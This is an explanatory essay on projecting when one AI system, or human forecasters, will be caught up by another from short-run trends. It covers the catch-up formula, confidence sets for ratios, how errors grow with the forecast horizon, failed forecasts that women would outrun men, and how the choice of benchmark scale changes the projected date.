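# Projecting when one AI system will catch up with another from short-run trends

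## What a catch-up projection is

A catch-up projection is an estimate of when a trailing AI system will match a more capable one, or a human standard, if recent rates of improvement continue. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test of forecasting skill called ForecastBench, reported that the best language model still predicted events less accurately than superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute's Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended a straight line through the models' past scores and found it would reach the superforecasters' level in November 2026.

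Many dated forecasts about AI use a method described in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026). The forecaster picks an indicator, estimates how fast it changes, and solves for the date when it crosses a threshold. In a catch-up projection, the threshold is another system's performance, which may also be changing. If it is, the forecaster needs both rates of change, and the projected date depends on the difference between them.

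### The terms and the formula

The leader is the more mature system, and the follower is the system that trails it. The leader can also be a group of human experts, whose average score usually serves as a fixed target. The level gap is the difference between leader and follower on some measure at one moment, and the closing rate is the follower's improvement rate minus the leader's. Parity means that the two perform equally well under a stated test of equality.

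Suppose the leader scores L today and gains a points a year, while the follower scores F and gains b points a year. After t years the leader stands at L + at and the follower at F + bt. Setting these equal and solving for t gives t = (L − F) / (b − a), or in words:

time to catch up = level gap / (follower's rate − leader's rate)

In an invented example, the leader scores 80 and gains 3 points a year, while the follower scores 60 and gains 8. The level gap is 20 points and the closing rate is 5 points a year, so the follower catches up in four years, when both score 92. An easy mistake is to divide the gap by the follower's own rate, which gives two and a half years. By then the follower has reached 80, but the leader has reached 87.5. That method is correct only when the leader's score doesn't change, as with a fixed human score. If the follower gains no faster than the leader, there is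 no catch-up date.

The time lag, unlike the catch-up time, is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. In the invented case, if the leader has always gained 3 points a year, it scored 60 six years and eight months ago. The follower is therefore nearly seven years behind but four years from catching up. These figures differ because the lag is measured from the leader's past scores, while the catch-up time depends on how both systems change from now on.

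Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, proposed reading charts horizontally, to measure how much time separates two series at a given level, as well as making the usual vertical comparison. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, later applied the same idea to AI models, defining the lag as the follower's release date minus the earliest date on which any leading model had reached the follower's score.

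Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports both measures. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. From January to late May 2026, the best models that anyone could download trailed the best models overall by an average of 8 points, or four months. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. Most of the difference between four and seven months comes from how Epoch decides that a follower has caught up. It counts a follower as level with an older leader unless the older leader is significantly better. If the follower must have the strictly higher score, the lag grows to six months.

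A forecaster can also measure the closing rate from the history of the gap itself, without estimating a separate rate for each side. The World Economic Forum's *Yes, we still need to measure the global gender gap* (2025) describes this method for an index of equality between women and men. The Forum divides the part of the gap that has closed since the first edition in 2006 by the number of years, then calculates how long the rest would take to close at that rate. In 2025 the result was 123 years, more than six times as long as the 19 years of data behind it. Projections about AI tend to be based on much less history but also cover shorter periods. The ForecastBench projection, for example, used models released over roughly two and a half years to project about a year ahead.

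### What the formula takes for granted

The arithmetic is trivial, so nearly everything that can go wrong lies in what a forecaster has to assume before doing it.

The formula treats both rates as known, but each is the slope of a line fitted to a few noisy scores. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Errors in both slopes carry over to the closing rate, which is often smaller than either slope, so a modest error in one of them can change the projected date by a large amount.

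The measure also has to be the right one, and someone must have applied it to both systems. The second condition fails surprisingly often. Costa assembled public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found METR measurements for 26 of them. All 26 were closed models, which users can reach only through their owners. None of the 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a METR measurement, so nobody could use those records to calculate when open models would match closed ones at long tasks.

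A catch-up projection assumes that both trend lines stay straight. Accuracy on a test cannot exceed 100%, so a line rising towards that ceiling must eventually bend, and a forecaster who uses it assumes that parity comes first. The projection also assumes that the process behind each line does not change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this among the limitations of trend extrapolation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They note that because extrapolation assumes continuity, it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

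The formula also implies that the two systems improve independently, because it gives each its own rate, but one system's progress often depends on the other's. A follower can learn from the leader's outputs or published methods. A follower can also speed up the leader. For example, Bastani and colleagues warn that superforecasters (the leader) may become more accurate by using language models (the follower).

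Finally, a projection needs a rule for how close two scores must be to count as parity, because noisy scores will almost never be exactly equal. The choice of rule can shift the projected date even when nobody disputes the data. The ECI lag of four or six months is an example.

### The races, and why anyone wants a date

This kind of projection can be applied to four races in AI. Language models are competing with human experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months on most recent measures. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the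 gap between the two countries' top models as almost completely closed. In self-driving cars, Tesla is trying to match Waymo, which began carrying paying passengers without a driver years earlier.

Spending decisions can depend on these dates. A company might put off paying for a closed model if a free one will be as good in four months, but might not if that will take three years. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, which Sarma and colleagues interpret as an implicit forecast of what AI will be able to do. They caution that a firm may also spend heavily because it fears a rival will reach those capabilities first, whatever it believes about when that will happen.

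For safety planning, the lag between closed and open models serves as a warning period. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. If that holds, defenders have about half a year after the first closed model gains a given hacking skill before anyone can download a model with the same skill and run it without the developer's safeguards.

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to preserve its lead, and the case for these restrictions is different if the lead is seven months than if it is close to nothing. Regulators also need advance notice, because writing rules takes longer than training models. Sarma and colleagues cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined the milestone and how much time they thought they had before it. They advise using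 forecasts to build scenarios rather than optimising plans around a single date, which seems right for catch-up dates as well.

### Why the data are usually short

Most catch-up projections use two or three years of scores, sometimes less. This is partly unavoidable, because new systems have no long history and the tests that measure them are often even newer.

The other reason is that older data may describe a different technology. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress changed around then. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, checked how well each predicted the later part, then added another observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines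 predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores rise by 14 points a year for leading reasoning models and 6 for leading non-reasoning ones. Extending the older, non-reasoning trend to June 2026 gives about 144 points, while the best model released by then scored 162. A forecaster who wanted the leader's current rate of progress was better off discarding the earlier models, even though that left only 13 record-setting releases to fit.

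Recent data are not always better. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows models few attempts and no outside tools, a single line through the whole period predicted best, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data there, so a break would have been hard to detect. Short runs also make it hard to know whether a trend has changed. In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr, who works on METR's measurements, estimates that METR's trend rests on effectively about 20 data points and thinks this is too few to tell a real break reliably from noise. A forecaster therefore has to choose between a long run of data, which may mix two technologies, and a short one, which may mostly reflect luck.

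### The case for a straight line

Given all these assumptions, one might expect serious forecasters to avoid straight lines. Many do not, and their reasons are fairly good.

A linear projection is simple and transparent. It rests on a gap and two rates, so a reader who doubts the result can put in other rates and see how far the date moves. In more detailed models, the most important assumption is often the value of a parameter that few readers could assess. METR gives an example from a forecast of when AI will be able to take over programming work. Changing one parameter, which governs how quickly progress accelerates, can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to settle its value.

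Straight-line projections also have a decent record over short spans, at least compared with guessing. According to joelbkr, people who follow AI closely tend to start out sceptical of these projections and change their minds after the projections keep proving more accurate than their own forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a similar pattern in birth rates. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling rates in several countries to level off, but the rates kept falling. The forecasters were right that the decline must end at some point, but they could not tell from this when it would end.

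*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is firmly critical of extrapolation but accepts that extending a line for another year or two often works reasonably well if the line has been steady for many years. Few lines in AI have been. Epoch AI has written that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks it cannot yet do at all. A straight line is therefore a reasonable way to project a follower that already scores 60 where the leader scores 80, but not one that scores zero, because it has no rate of improvement to extend.

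A statistical argument also supports forecasting from trends, but it supports catch-up projections less than other forecasts. METR stands by its long-run trend, in which the length of task that models can complete doubles every six to seven months, but acknowledges that its figure for any single model is imprecise. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiplications, and the data cover such a wide range that errors in individual points hardly affect the slope. For example, it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, could manage tasks of half a second or three seconds. But a catch-up date depends on the level gap as well as the slopes, and the gap is calculated from the imprecise scores of individual models. METR considers it pointless to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and in a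 close race the whole level gap may be no bigger than that.

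## How uncertain a catch-up date is

In the invented example, a gap of 20 points and a closing rate of 5 points a year gave a wait of four years. Suppose each system's rate could be off by up to 2 points a year. The follower then gains between 6 and 10 points a year and the leader between 1 and 5, so the closing rate lies between 1 and 9. Catching up could therefore take anywhere from 2.2 to 20 years.

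The range is lopsided because the catch-up time is the gap divided by the closing rate. Raising the rate from 5 points a year to 9 brings the date forward by less than two years, while lowering it from 5 to 1 delays the date by sixteen. As the rate approaches zero, the wait grows without limit, reaching 40 years at half a point a year and 200 years at a tenth of a point. The range is also wide because the combined error of 4 points is four fifths of the closing rate, even though an error of 2 points is only a quarter of the follower's rate of 8.

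This is the worst case, with both errors at their limits in opposite directions. If the 2-point margins are 95% confidence intervals and the errors are independent, the margin on the closing rate is about 2.8 points (the square root of 2² + 2²). The closing rate is then between 2.2 and 7.8, and the wait is between 2.6 and 9.2 years. The range can be narrower still if the same thing distorts both scores. For example, if a test becomes slightly easier for everyone, both rates rise and much of the error cancels.

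### When the closing rate may be zero

Statisticians have long studied this problem because many quantities are ratios of two noisy measurements. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains the standard solution, which E. C. Fieller worked out from the 1930s onwards. The same solution applies to a fixed target, such as a human score, because finding the date when a fitted line reaches that score means dividing by the line's slope.

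Fieller's method tests each possible wait until catch-up. If the true wait is t years, the measured gap minus t times the measured closing rate should be zero, apart from noise. A significance test checks whether the measurements are compatible with that, and the confidence set contains every t that passes. The set is an ordinary interval, with an earliest and a latest date, if the closing rate is clearly different from zero; otherwise it has no upper limit.

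If the margin on each rate in the invented case were 4 points instead of 2, and the gap were known exactly, the closing rate would lie between −0.7 and 10.7 points a year. The positive rates allow any wait of 1.9 years or more. At the negative rates, the follower is falling further behind, so the two straight lines met only in the past, if at all. The confidence set therefore includes "never", and we can conclude from the data only that parity is unlikely within 1.9 years.

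*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) shows the same result with a drawing. The horizontal axis is the closing rate, the vertical axis is the gap, and the measured pair is a point. The slope of the line from the origin to that point is the wait. The uncertainty forms an ellipse around the point, and the lines from the origin that pass through the ellipse give the possible waits. If the ellipse touches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical, which means an infinite wait. If the ellipse covers the origin, every line from the origin passes through it, so the data rule out no date, past or future. This can easily happen in a close race, where both the gap and the closing rate are small.

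According to a mathematical result that Franz reports, a method that always gives finite limits for a ratio, and so always gives two finite catch-up dates, may fall short of its stated confidence by an arbitrarily large amount. The Taylor or delta method, a common approximation, has this problem because it puts equal margins on both sides of the central estimate. In the invented case with 2-point margins, it gives 1.7 to 6.3 years, while Fieller's method gives 2.6 to 9.2. With 4-point margins, the delta method's latest date is 8.5 years away, although the data do not rule out that the follower never catches up. Franz's simulations show that the approximation works well when the denominator is large compared with its error, so it is safe for a follower that is closing the gap quickly and steadily.

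If the errors follow a normal distribution, the gap divided by the closing rate has no mean. A forecaster who simulates thousands of possible closing rates and computes a date from each will therefore get an average date that does not converge, even with more draws. The median is usable, and so is the share of simulations in which the follower has caught up by a given year.

### How errors grow with the horizon

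So far we have assumed that the true rates are constant and only the measurements are noisy. Actual progress is also faster in some years than in others. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models this variation and tests the model on the costs of many technologies, from transistors to beer.

The logarithm of a technology's cost can be modeled as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate because each year starts from wherever the previous one ended. If we instead fit a straight line through the data and treat the scatter around it as noise, a bad year has no effect on later years, because costs return to the line.

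The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, then extends it τ years from the latest value. If the shocks are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error of the forecast is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the squared yearly noise, where the yearly noise is the standard deviation of the shocks. The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that have yet to happen. It would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift: a drift that is slightly wrong puts the forecast further off every year, and more past data make it less wrong. The fraction in front allows for the fact that the forecaster has to estimate the size of the noise as well. It is large only when m is small, and the formula needs m to be greater than 3.

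For a forecast five years ahead with m = 5, the expected squared error is 2 × (5 + 5) = 20, so the typical error is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 times the yearly noise. With m = 20, the typical error is about 2.6 times the yearly noise. The table gives the typical error for other cases, in multiples of the yearly noise.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 10 past changes | 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
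| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Once a forecast looks further ahead than the data reach back, error in the estimated drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks do. Most AI series are two or three years long, so this happens early. Monthly scores over the same three years would give a better estimate of the noise but the same estimate of the drift, because the average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years.

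The cost of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10% a year from 1980, with yearly noise of about 15%. At that rate, the cost falls by roughly 40% in five years. But a five-year forecast based on only five past changes has a typical error of a factor of almost two in either direction, which is larger than the expected progress.

### Testing the error formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with statistically significant improvement. For each one, they went back to every possible year, estimated the drift from the previous five changes, and forecast the cost in each later year with data. This gave 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead. Most series were too short to test alone, so they divided each error by the technology's own noise and pooled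 the results.

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way and so cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond extended the model with a parameter for this correlation, and with a value of 0.63 the predicted errors matched the observed ones closely at almost every horizon. However, they chose that value to fit the errors, and estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The match is still fairly impressive, since a single value had to work for 20 horizons at once. Multiplying the errors in the table by about 1.4, the square root of two, roughly corrects for the underestimate.

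There are two reasons to expect larger errors in AI. Farmer and Lafond excluded the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, which a forecaster at the time could not have identified. They also studied costs, which can keep falling by the same percentage for decades, while many AI scores have a maximum.

They also found that faster-improving technologies are noisier. Across the 53 technologies, yearly noise was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of yearly improvement, both on the log scale. They had no prior reason to expect this, but suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors accept more risk for higher returns.

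This makes a race between two fast-improving technologies hard to project. Suppose the leader improves by 0.40 a year on the log scale and the follower by 0.50. By Farmer and Lafond's relationship, their yearly noise would be about 0.32 and 0.40, which combine to 0.51 if the shocks are independent. The closing rate is only 0.10, so it would take about a century of data for that rate to be two standard errors above zero. For solar panels against a competitor with a constant price, the closing rate is also 0.10, but the noise is 0.15, so nine years are enough. If shocks hit both technologies together, the data needed would cover considerably less than a century, but probably still more than the two or three years that AI forecasters usually have.

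### The probability of being ahead by a given date

Farmer and Lafond's method gives the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another in any future year, rather than a single catch-up date. The forecast of each technology's log cost is a normal distribution. If the two forecasts are independent, the difference between them is also normal. Its mean is today's difference plus the closing rate times the number of years, and its variance is the sum of the two forecast variances. The probability that the follower has overtaken the leader is the share of this distribution where the follower is cheaper.

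The paper's example compares solar panels in 2013 with a hypothetical competitor that costs a third as much and is not getting cheaper on average. The central forecasts cross after about 11 years, in 2024. In that year solar has a 50% chance of being cheaper, however noisy the competitor's price is. If the competitor's price never moves, the paper's equation gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years and a 78% chance after 20. If the competitor's price is as noisy as solar's, the chances are about 18% and 71%. More noise therefore makes both an early and a late crossing more likely.

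In the long run, the probability levels off below 100%, at the probability that the true closing rate is positive. The possibility that the rate is zero or negative is also what makes Fieller's set unbounded. For solar, with 33 past changes and a fixed competitor, the limit is above 99%. With five past changes, it would be roughly 85%, leaving about a 15% chance that solar would never establish a lasting lead.

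These figures give the chance that the follower is ahead in a particular year. The chance that it has been ahead at least once by then is higher, because two noisy series can cross more than once. AI models leapfrog each other with every release, so anyone who wants a catch-up date should decide which of these two events counts as catching up.

### Two forecasts that women would outrun men

The best-known catch-up projections outside technology are about running. In *Will women soon outrun men?*, a letter to *Nature*, Whipp and Ward (1992) plotted the average speed of world-record runs by decade. For distances from 200 to 1,500 metres, men's records had risen by about 6 to 8 metres per minute each decade and women's by 14 to 18. In the marathon, men's had risen by 9 and women's by 38. Extending the lines, they projected that women would catch up at the shorter distances in the first half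 of the twenty-first century and in the marathon in 1998.

They admitted this seemed improbable, since no female record holder could have met the men's qualifying standard for the 1992 Olympics. They based their argument on the rates of improvement, which were strikingly different.

Twelve years later, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004), in *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, fitted straight lines to the men's and women's winning times in the Olympic 100 metres. The lines crossed just before the 2156 Games, for which the projected winning times were 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The 95% interval for the crossing date ran from 2064 to 2788.

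This interval shows how lopsided a ratio's range can be, extending 92 years before the central date and 632 years after it. Based on the published figures, women were closing the gap by about 0.006 seconds a year. A crossing in 2788 would require a rate of only about 0.001 seconds a year. With slightly noisier data, the slowest plausible rate would have reached zero, and the interval would have had no upper limit.

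The 95% interval also covers only the uncertainty about where the two straight lines lie, and assumes that progress is linear. In a letter reproduced in Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, Kenneth Rice pointed out that the same analysis implies someone would run the race in less than zero seconds by about 2636. The interval ends about 150 years after that, so it includes years for which the model predicts impossible times.

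Another critic, Rohrer (2024), argues in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap* that results from many competitions, or world records, would have been more reliable than Olympic finals, each a single ten-second race held every four years. He also points out that the two forecasts contradict each other. Whipp and Ward assumed that speed rises in a straight line, while Tatem and colleagues assumed that time falls in one. Speed is distance divided by time, so they can't both be right. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* (2012) fitted curves that level off and predicted that women would always be slower over 100 metres. The 2004 forecast may not have been entirely serious. Calling Bullshit, whose writers know some of the researchers by reputation, suggests it was meant as a joke about extrapolation, but Peter Atkinson, one of the four researchers,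 defended the trend in a University of Southampton press release, *Women tracking men in the 100 metre sprint* (2004).

Whipp and Ward's marathon forecast failed first. In April 1998, Tegla Loroupe set a women's world record of 2:20:47, about 14 minutes slower than the men's, according to Inverse's *Olympic Limits*. Sportscience News' *The Gender Gap* had already reported in 1997 that the fastest women were getting slower while the men continued to improve. Whipp and Ward's forecasts for shorter distances extend to 2050, but they are not on course to come true. Rohrer calculates that the average gap between men's and women's records in Olympic running events grew from 10.2% in January 1990 to 11.2% in January 2024.

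The 2004 forecast extends more than a century into the future, so only its early stages can be checked. Calling Bullshit added the results of the 2008, 2012 and 2016 Games, all of which fell within the original confidence intervals. The men's line hardly changed, but the women's became flatter, which delayed the projected crossing by more than eighty years even though the new results were consistent with the model.

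At the 2024 Paris Olympics, Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres in 9.79 seconds (World Athletics, 2024), and Julien Alfred won the women's in 10.72, in pouring rain (World Athletics, *Alfred storms to historic 100m win at Paris 2024 Olympics*, 2024). Extending the 2004 lines gives about 9.55 and 10.30, so both winners were slower than projected, the woman by more, and the gap was 0.93 seconds instead of about 0.75. One wet race is weak evidence, but larger samples show a similar pattern. *Expanding the Gap* (Hallam and Amorim, 2022) compared the top 20 men and women in each year from 2001 to 2020 and found a gap over 100 metres of between 9.75% and 11%, with no drastic change. On those figures the gap is closing at a rate close to zero, so nobody can give a latest date for the crossing.

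### Projecting just after a fast run

The running forecasts were also less reliable because of when people made them. Women's marathon times fell quickly in the 1970s and early 1980s, as women gained more chances to compete and earn money from the sport, but Rohrer shows that progress slowed abruptly later in the 1980s. Whipp and Ward fitted one line through both periods. They probably would not have written their letter to *Nature* without the earlier surge, because there would have been much less to extrapolate.

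After a follower has improved unusually fast, people tend to ask when it will catch up. Some of that improvement is usually luck, so the measured closing rate will be too high on average, even if the method of estimating it is unbiased. Suppose that many followers are all closing by 2 points a year, that estimates of this rate have a standard error of 2 points, and that forecasters publish a projection only when the estimate is at least 4 points a year. About one in six estimates meets this threshold, and those average 5 points a year. With a gap of 20 points, a rate of 5 gives a wait of four years, as in the invented example, but at the true rate of 2 the wait is ten years.

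Confidence intervals do not correct for this. Franz warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is bounded, the true confidence level of the published intervals can be arbitrarily low. Publishing a catch-up date only when the follower is clearly gaining is the same kind of selective reporting. Farmer and Lafond's error formula does not include the effect either, because they made forecasts from every possible year, after slow runs as well as fast ones.

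In the Olympic results, the projected catch-up date depends heavily on the starting year. The gap between the men's and women's winning times was 1.4 seconds in 1928 and 0.93 seconds in Paris in 2024, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero in about 2214. Starting instead from 1952, when the gap was 1.1 seconds, gives a date of about 2418, and starting from 2004, when it was 1.08 seconds, gives about 2148. The earliest date therefore comes from starting in a year when the gap was unusually wide. It had been under one second at four of the five Games before 2004.

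Some forecasting methods reduce the effect of a lucky run by assuming that a recent trend will gradually weaken. The cleanest check is to leave out the results that prompted the question and estimate how fast the gap is closing from later results. New AI models appear so often that this may take only a few months.

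## How the choice of measure changes the date

The two running forecasts contradicted each other because one used speeds and the other used times. People who forecast AI progress have many more measures to choose from, and some of these give dates centuries apart for the same results.

Suppose a system completes 80% of its tasks one year and 90% the next, and we want to know when it will reach 99.9%, or one failure in a thousand. If accuracy keeps rising by 10 percentage points a year, the system will gain the remaining 9.9 points in about one more year. But the error rate also halved, from 20% to 10%. It must fall by a further factor of 100 to reach 0.1%, which takes about 6.6 years if it keeps halving every year. We could also count tasks per failure, which rose from 5 to 10. If that number keeps rising by 5 a year, it will take 198 years to reach the target of 1,000.

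All three forecasts assume steady progress from the same two results, so "linear" is meaningless unless the forecaster names the measure. If errors halve every year, a linear projection of accuracy gives a date more than five years too early, and a linear projection of tasks per failure gives one 191 years too late. The dates differ this much because the target is far away. For a target of 95%, the three forecasts are six months, one year and two years.

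The choice of measure can even determine whether the follower appears to be gaining on the leader. Suppose that over a year the leader's accuracy rose from 98% to 99% and the follower's from 80% to 90%. The gap in accuracy shrank from 18 points to 9, and at that pace it will close in another year. But both error rates halved, so the follower still fails ten times as often as the leader and, by that measure, isn't catching up. In tasks per failure, the gap doubled from 45 to 90. The table adds a fourth measure, the logarithm of the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which is the basis of several AI ratings.

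| Straight line in | Years to 99.9% | Years to catch the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 1.0 | 1 |
| Log odds of success | 5.8 | 22 |
| Log of the error rate | 6.6 | Never (constant ratio) |
| Tasks per failure | 198 | Never (gap widens) |

### Floors and ceilings

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which doesn't reflect differences between models that all score 0% or all score 100%, even if one model scoring 0% is much closer to succeeding than another.

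The usable range of a benchmark is often narrower than 0 to 100%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing earns 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024 the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. When the leader reaches a ceiling like this, its score stops rising while the follower's keeps rising, so the gap in scores closes even if the follower is not catching up in ability.

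A hidden ceiling also distorts error rates. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The error rate therefore fell by just over a quarter, from 13.6% to 9.8%. If faulty questions account for 7 percentage points of the error rate in both years, the avoidable error rate fell by more than half, from 6.6% to 2.8%. A forecaster who doesn't know about the faulty questions will underestimate past progress and may then project scores that no model can reach.

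METR's measure of task length also has a ceiling, but there the effect is a wider margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of what it couldn't do, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The leader usually reaches such a ceiling first, so the level gap becomes hard to measure even when the follower's score is still fairly precise.

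### Error rates, ratings and task lengths

Percentages make the last improvements in success rate look small. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point but removes nine failures in ten. Error rates and tasks per failure avoid this problem. Tasks per failure is similar to the distance a self-driving car covers between human interventions. On a logarithmic scale, error rates and tasks per failure give the same date, because one doubles whenever the other halves. The 198-year figure came from assuming that tasks per failure grows by 5 a year instead of doubling.

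Elo ratings, which originated in chess, measure how often one system beats another. If A and B have ratings a and b, the probability that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in the leader's favor. If a follower starts 400 points behind and gains 100 points a year on the leader, it catches up in four years. Its win rate against the leader rises from 9% to 15% in the first year. A straight line through those two figures would reach 50% nearly six years later, about twice the three years the follower still needs.

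Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that Fable 5 scored 1,932 on a test of office work, up 2.2% from 1,890 for an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The 42-point lead means Fable 5 should win about 56% of comparisons with Opus 4.8. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change that expected win rate, but it would reduce the percentage increase from 2.2% to 1.5%.

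Competitive ratings can also reach something like a ceiling. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of chess engines, which draw so often from the normal starting position that tournaments use unbalanced positions to separate them. The essay also shows that an advance can look much larger or smaller depending on whether task length is plotted in hours or on a logarithmic scale. METR's estimate of task length rose from just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6. In hours, that increase was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, while on a logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings. Across METR's set of tasks, each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved goes with roughly one doubling of task length, so a linear rise in the percentage solved corresponds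 to exponential growth in task length.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for models near its own difficulty, and models pass through that range quickly. The ECI covers a longer period because it draws on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version. They give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

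expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model does not need a score on every benchmark. If one benchmark links models A and B and another links B and C, the fit can place all three on the same scale. The calculation does not use release dates, so any steady rise in ability over time comes from the scores.

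The ECI formula is close to Elo's, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each extra point of ability adds a fixed amount to a model's log odds of success on a given benchmark, but the amount varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the leaders' recent pace of 14 points a year, that improvement would take about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

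We can use the same formula to see how a benchmark's floor and ceiling affect the gap between two models' scores. Suppose two models take ARC-AGI every year. The follower starts at 126 ECI points and the leader at 134, and both gain 14 points a year. The gap between their ARC-AGI scores is 7 percentage points in the first year, 39 in the second, 11 in the third and less than 1 in the fourth. A line through the second and third years would give parity within five months of the third test, although the follower stays 8 ECI points behind throughout.

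The size of an ECI point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is one twentieth of the gap between them. The zero is also arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130, and there is no maximum score. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length.

### How far to trust ECI forecasts

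Ho and colleagues tested the index with a hindcast, fitting a straight line to the leading models released before September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The line was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models appeared just then. They chose that date as the worst case, so a small miss is fairly encouraging, though it is only one test. When they added sparser data from before 2023, the estimated rate of progress was lower and the hindcast missed by more.

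Ho and colleagues also refitted the model 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks. On the paper's original scale, where the leaders gained 0.55 units a year, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. A rise that would take three years at the central rate would take about 2.6 years at the top of that range and 3.8 years at the bottom. They call their three-year forecast naive because it leaves out the causes of progress. Growth in computing power could slow, for example, or AI systems could speed up AI research.

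In September 2026, Epoch AI projected that the next record-setting model would score 168.0 points if released on 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. That interval is nearly 10 points wide, or about eight months of progress.

More fundamentally, ECI points may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* traces their spacing to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, which makes going from 50% to 73% count as the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues found that straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fit about as well, so you can't tell from the benchmark scores alone which spacing is right. The essay also suggests that the apparent acceleration in 2024 may partly reflect new maths and coding benchmarks, which separate models more sharply than the older ones.

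The choice of scale matters more for projecting when one model will catch up than for judging whether it already has. Stretching or squeezing parts of a scale never changes which of two models is ahead, so it can't change whether the follower has caught up. It does change the gap between their scores and how fast that gap closes, and therefore the projected date.

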